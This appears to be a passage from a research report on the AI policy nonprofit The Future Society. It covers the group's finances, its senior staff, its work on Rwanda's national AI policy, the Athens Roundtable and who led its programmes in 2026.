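In the tax data, spending grew more slowly than revenue until 2024:

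| | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $755,388 | $2,173,381 | $3,406,697 |
| Spending | $725,188 | $1,193,671 | about $1.9 million |
| Surplus | $30,200 | $979,710 | about $1.5 million |

Spending rose by about 60% in Moës's first year, slightly faster than revenue. TFS was still raising money faster than it could or wanted to spend it, and it ended 2024 with enough to cover nearly two more years at the new rate of spending.

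The tax returns give only a rough idea of staff numbers. According to ProPublica, five people, including Moës, each earned more than $100,000 in 2024, about $614,000 in total. This left about $1.3 million for everyone else, events and overheads, which would fit a staff of ten to twenty. The 2021 budget is unlikely to have paid for more than ten people at similar salaries.

Kindora, a company that matches nonprofits with funders, has compiled TFS's grants from tax returns. The largest source is the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which gave $1.8 million in two grants. The Future of Life Institute gave $155,000, Vanguard Charitable $126,000 and Founders Pledge $47,000. The listed grants add up to about $2.2 million, but Kindora's total is $4.5 million, so the list is incomplete. It also has no dates, so it does not show which donors Moës brought in. Nearly nine-tenths of the listed money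 came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable, which mainly pass on money from donors who recommend where it should go and whose names need not be public. The people who chose to support TFS are therefore mostly unknown.

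## Three senior staff: Yolanda Lannquist, Niki Iliadis and Caroline Jeanmaire

When Moës became executive director in 2024, he took over programmes that other people had built. Yolanda Lannquist, who had run TFS's work on national AI strategies in Africa, left her post that year and now advises TFS from outside. Niki Iliadis, who had run the Athens Roundtable, stayed and now leads a larger programme. Caroline Jeanmaire worked for TFS in its early years, left for a research centre in California and seems to have returned by October 2025, though the evidence for this is thin.

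### Yolanda Lannquist

Lannquist was director of global AI governance from 2019 to 2024, according to her profile in the OECD's directory of experts. She earned a master's degree at the Kennedy School, where TFS began, and had advised large companies on machine learning as a consultant in Copenhagen. Like Moës, she belongs to the OECD's expert groups on AI incidents and on risk and accountability.

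Between 2020 and 2025 she led the development of four national AI strategies in Africa, working with government ministries and GIZ, the German development agency. The profile doesn't name the four countries, but Rwanda was clearly one. She seems to have continued the work after leaving the organisation, since these dates run a year past her time as director and she now advises both GIZ and TFS. TFS no longer has a programme for national AI strategies. The closest thing is a strand of its international programme that, according to TFS's *International AI Governance*, helps governments, mostly "middle powers", adopt rules for powerful AI systems.

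### How TFS helped to write Rwanda's policy

TFS had analysed other countries' AI strategies for a World Bank programme on digital development. In 2020 it used that experience to start advising governments directly, mainly in the Global South. Lannquist presented TFS's project in Rwanda on 3 November at the Internet Governance Forum session *National AI Strategies & AI for Sustainable Development* (2020), alongside her colleague Philip Gasaatura and Kim Schulte of FAIR Forward, GIZ's programme on AI. According to TFS's description of the session on the forum's website, Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation and its utilities regulator, RURA, had engaged TFS for 2020 and 2021, and FAIR Forward managed the project.

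*The National AI Policy* (2023), by Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, shows the method in use. It was based on a diagnostic assessment of what Rwanda already had and what held it back. Little of the country's data was digital, and most of it was inaccessible. Start-ups had trouble getting computing power and finance, and few ministries used AI.

The partners then consulted the people the policy would affect through eight workshops with over 120 participants, eight surveys, and interviews with people from different sectors. They also used the consultation to identify five industries where AI seemed most likely to bring benefits: healthcare, banking and digital payments, e-commerce and trade, transport, and agriculture. The consultation was much smaller than the Global Civic Debate, but it was meant to inform a specific government document.

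The drafters then sorted the policy's six priority areas by function. Skills, infrastructure and data are "enablers", adoption by government and adoption by business are "accelerators", and ethical guidelines are the one "safeguard". Fourteen recommendations follow from these areas, including an apprenticeship programme, a data-sharing task force, a fund to share the risk of public-sector projects and a network of AI ethics officers across government. RURA wrote the ethical guidelines separately.

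The last part of the document is an implementation plan. It divides each priority area into activities, such as a survey of the country's readiness for cloud computing, and gives each one a lead institution and a place in a five-year timetable starting in the 2023/24 financial year. The full version also has budgets. The plan is probably the most useful part of the document, since a ministry can see what it is supposed to do and when. But many of the indicators only count activity, such as the number of professionals trained or people reached by an awareness campaign. The plan also made a new Responsible AI Office the lead for several activities, although the government had not yet created it.

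The cabinet approved the policy on 20 April 2023, more than a year after the period for which Rwanda had originally engaged TFS.

The ministry credits itself and RURA with developing the policy and lists TFS as one of three supporters, with FAIR Forward and the Rwandan branch of the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, a network linked to the World Economic Forum, so it is unclear how much TFS wrote. The policy's executive summary opens with almost the same two sentences that TFS had used to describe its session in 2020. Both texts contain the phrases "dramatically improve lives and livelihoods" and "inextricably connected", in the same order and for the same purpose. TFS probably drafted at least that passage, unless both texts came from an earlier document. The policy also recommends that Rwanda take part in the OECD, UNESCO and the Global Partnership on AI, where Miailhe held seats,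 but most advisers would have suggested the same bodies.

### What Rwanda did with it

The approved policy had little funding at first. The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, reported in 2023 that it would cost $76.5 million over five years, and that at least $1.2 million of that, or about 1.6%, was already funded or budgeted.

Rwanda has since carried out some of it. On 8 June 2026 the cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency, which builds on the 2023 policy, according to The New Times' *Govt to set up national artificial intelligence agency*, which also mentions an AI Scaling Hub backed by about 25 billion Rwandan francs. iAfrica, a technology news site, reports that the agency takes over the duties of an AI office inside the ministry. The government thus seems to have set up something like the office the policy recommended, then replaced it with a larger, separate body.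 The International Science Council (2026) still describes the country's AI ecosystem as in its early stages, though growing rapidly.

This result is more substantial than any reported from the Dubai meetings, because a government adopted a document that TFS had helped write and then set up an institution based on it. But Rwanda wanted such a policy before it engaged TFS, and would probably have produced one with another adviser.

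### Who shaped the policies of Rwanda and Ghana

Thompson Gyedu Kwarkye, a researcher at University College Dublin, compared how Rwanda and Ghana made their AI policies and summarised the findings in UCD's *AI policies in Africa* (2025). Kwarkye concludes that making AI policy is a political process rather than a neutral technical one, and that institutions with different interests and visions of the future compete in it. Rwanda consulted local and foreign bodies on its policy, including the ministry, the Rwandan Space Agency, TFS and FAIR Forward. In Ghana, the communications ministry held workshops with start-ups, academics, telecom companies and public institutions.

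Kwarkye describes Rwanda's attitude to global technology powers as "defensive" and Ghana's as "accommodative". Rwanda ties control of data to national security because of its history of identity-based violence, and it chooses partners that let it follow its own policy. Ghana treats AI more as a way to attract foreign investment. On this reading, Rwanda chose TFS as a partner and could direct it, which fits with the government having commissioned the work.

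The Rwandan policy is less defensive than this suggests. Rwanda seems to want foreign companies to come, on terms that it sets. The policy requires foreign cloud companies to register with the national cybersecurity agency and plans audits to check their compliance. But it also calls for partnerships with "global players" on digital infrastructure and for giving Rwandan companies and researchers access to international cloud services.

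Foreign organisations had a role in both Ghana and Rwanda. According to KNUST's *Ghana Advances National AI Strategy with Multi-Stakeholder Consultation*, a laboratory at that Ghanaian university coordinated the strategy process, and the British High Commission helped host a consultation. Rwanda relied more on outside advisers. Kwarkye names TFS only in connection with Rwanda, but Ghana could still be another of Lannquist's four countries.

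The study identifies the participants but does not trace particular clauses to any of them. It therefore supports the claim that TFS was one of several influences on Rwanda's policy, but gives little evidence of how large that influence was. Kwarkye recommends more investment in local infrastructure and start-ups, joint bargaining through the African Union, and policies based on African ethical principles such as communal rights. These recommendations favour less reliance on outside help.

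### Niki Iliadis

Before joining TFS, Iliadis managed the British Parliament's All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, which gathered evidence on the economic and social effects of AI. She was at one time TFS's senior AI policy researcher and worked on national AI policies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Niki Iliadis*. She then became director of AI and the rule of law, in charge of the Athens Roundtable and US policy work, according to the OECD's *Niki Iliadis*. She may have held that title by October 2023, when the OECD published her article on that year's Roundtable.

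Iliadis now leads TFS's work on international AI governance, including its dealings with the OECD, the UN and UNESCO, according to TFS's *Niki Iliadis*. The Roundtable remains part of her job. None of these profiles gives dates for her promotions, but her new post covers much of what Lannquist's title described, so Iliadis probably took it on after Lannquist left in 2024.

The publications on her TFS page include *Weaving a Safety Net*, a report on the international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. TFS published it in late 2024, before the network's first meeting in San Francisco. The OECD's *Safer together* summarises the report's argument. If the institutes accepted each other's test results, a developer would not have to repeat the same evaluation in every country. The institutes could also specialise, with some working on incidents and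 others on technical tests, but an institute that relied on a partner would be exposed if the two governments fell out.

The report then compared three ways to run the network:

- Members could take turns, as in the G7, which would share influence but lose experience at each handover.
- One country could host a permanent office, which would provide continuity but might look biased.
- The UN or the OECD could host it, which would bring in countries without institutes of their own but slow the network down and draw attention away from the most advanced models.

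This is more practical than much of TFS's earlier writing on global governance because it deals with a decision an existing organisation had to make.

### The Athens Roundtable

TFS co-founded the Athens Roundtable in 2019 and has described it as a place where officials, companies, academics and civil society groups who might not otherwise meet can talk. The fourth edition was held at the European Parliament in Brussels on 1 and 2 December 2022, while the EU was still writing the AI Act, and covered how to implement and enforce AI rules. The fifth, the last before Miailhe stepped down, was held in Washington on 30 November and 1 December 2023. It covered generative AI and foundation models, the large models on which developers build other products, and TFS drew eight recommendations from it.

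TFS and UNESCO reached far more people with a related project, an online course on AI in the justice system. Over 4,400 people from more than 140 countries registered for the pilot, though many people who sign up for online courses do not finish them.

The seventh edition met on 4 December 2025 at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, with the OECD and UNESCO as partners. The OECD's *Facing the stakes of AI together* (2025) says that the Greek president was its patron and that it was an official preparatory event for the February 2026 AI summit in India. The evening before, the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems and people, hosted a reception for the speakers at the House of Lords, according to its *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* (2025).

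About 140 people attended, according to TFS's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026). The speakers included UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, an adviser from the EU's AI Office, and staff from Anthropic, NATO and the British AI Security Institute. Panels filled the morning, and the afternoon had two closed sessions, one on red lines and one on serious incidents.

In its account of the day, TFS says that incidents can show that a model is approaching or has crossed a red line, and that a record of incidents can help governments decide where new lines should go. The participants discussed possible red lines for weapons of mass destruction, lethal autonomous weapons, cyberattacks, AI control of critical infrastructure, and large-scale manipulation. For incidents, they discussed common reporting, early warnings and secure ways to share information. TFS also favours strengthening existing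 international forums over relying mainly on new institutions, whereas in 2018 it proposed several new ones.

The Roundtable's clearest effect has been on TFS itself. After the Brussels edition on enforcement, TFS published its memo on enforcing the AI Act and its blueprint for the AI Office. The London sessions led into TFS's 2026 work on incident reporting and on red lines that inspectors could enforce. In October it followed with two articles on how governments can detect incidents at home and warn one another.

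An effect on governments is harder to establish. Less than three weeks after the London meeting, Bloomberg ran a story headlined "Tracking AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support", which TFS lists on its press page. The idea clearly had backers in the United States, but they may not have got it from London. By November 2026, 30 countries and the EU had endorsed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, according to TFS's *Research and Insights*. TFS responded with five recommendations, the first being that governments agree on rules that others can verify. That suggests the call expressed a shared aim and left verification, the hardest part, for later. The call is close to what the Roundtable had discussed, but this is weak evidence of influence because so many groups were pressing for similar measures by then.

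As of 6 November 2026, TFS's list of publications had no announcement of an eighth Roundtable, although earlier editions usually met around the start of December. TFS's profile *George Gor* describes the Nairobi staff member as currently helping to organise the Roundtable, so TFS does not seem to have abandoned it.

### Caroline Jeanmaire

Jeanmaire was an AI policy researcher and project manager at TFS while it was still close to Harvard. According to the Foresight Institute's *Caroline Jeanmaire*, she helped organise both Dubai forums and in 2019 managed two of the committees, one on the geopolitics of AI and one on an international panel for AI research. She also wrote about the results of the Global Civic Debate and about how American and Chinese companies could cooperate on AI.

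Her background suited this work well. TFS was arguing for an AI panel modelled on the one for climate science, and she had attended UN climate negotiations since 2015, including as part of the French delegation. She also had a master's degree from Peking University and spoke Mandarin.

By 2020 she had moved to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where she studied how countries could coordinate on AI safety and led the centre's external partnerships. The centre later organised the Global Call for AI Red Lines with TFS. She and Russell were both links between the two organisations years before that campaign.

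The evidence for her return is an entry in *The Future Society Employee Directory* from LeadIQ, a company that sells business contact details. In October 2025 the directory listed a "C. J." as interim director of US AI governance. The initials and the subject both fit Jeanmaire, but the entry gives no full name or start date. The directory is also uneven. Its "Y. R.", director of European AI governance, matches a real member of staff, but it omits Moës from the leadership and gives a total of 33 employees while its regional figures add up to 41. Jeanmaire probably held the post, but it is unclear when she returned, how long she stayed and what she published in that time.

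### Programme directors in late 2026

TFS has three programmes and names Iliadis as head of the international one. The best source on who leads the European one is the OECD's profile *Yohann Ralle*, which was online in February 2026 and lists Ralle as director. Moës and then Emily Gillett held the job before him, and LeadIQ's "Y. R." suggests that he was in post by October 2025.

Ralle had been France's deputy national coordinator for AI and co-led a national strategy with over €1.2 billion in public investment. Before that, he worked on the United Kingdom's first AI strategy and at two British regulators. His brief at TFS is to advance European "sovereignty and safety" in AI together. This helps to explain why TFS published so much in 2026 on computing capacity and dependence on foreign suppliers, which seem far from its work on red lines but close to Ralle's work for the French government.

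TFS labels the third programme "AI Security Policy" in one menu on its website and "U.S AI Governance" in another, so it has probably renamed its American programme without updating one of the links.

| Programme | Director | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| International AI governance | Niki Iliadis | TFS profile, updated in or after March 2026 |
| European AI governance | Yohann Ralle | OECD profile, February 2026 |
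| AI security policy, probably once US AI governance | Unknown | LeadIQ's "C. J.", interim director in October 2025 |
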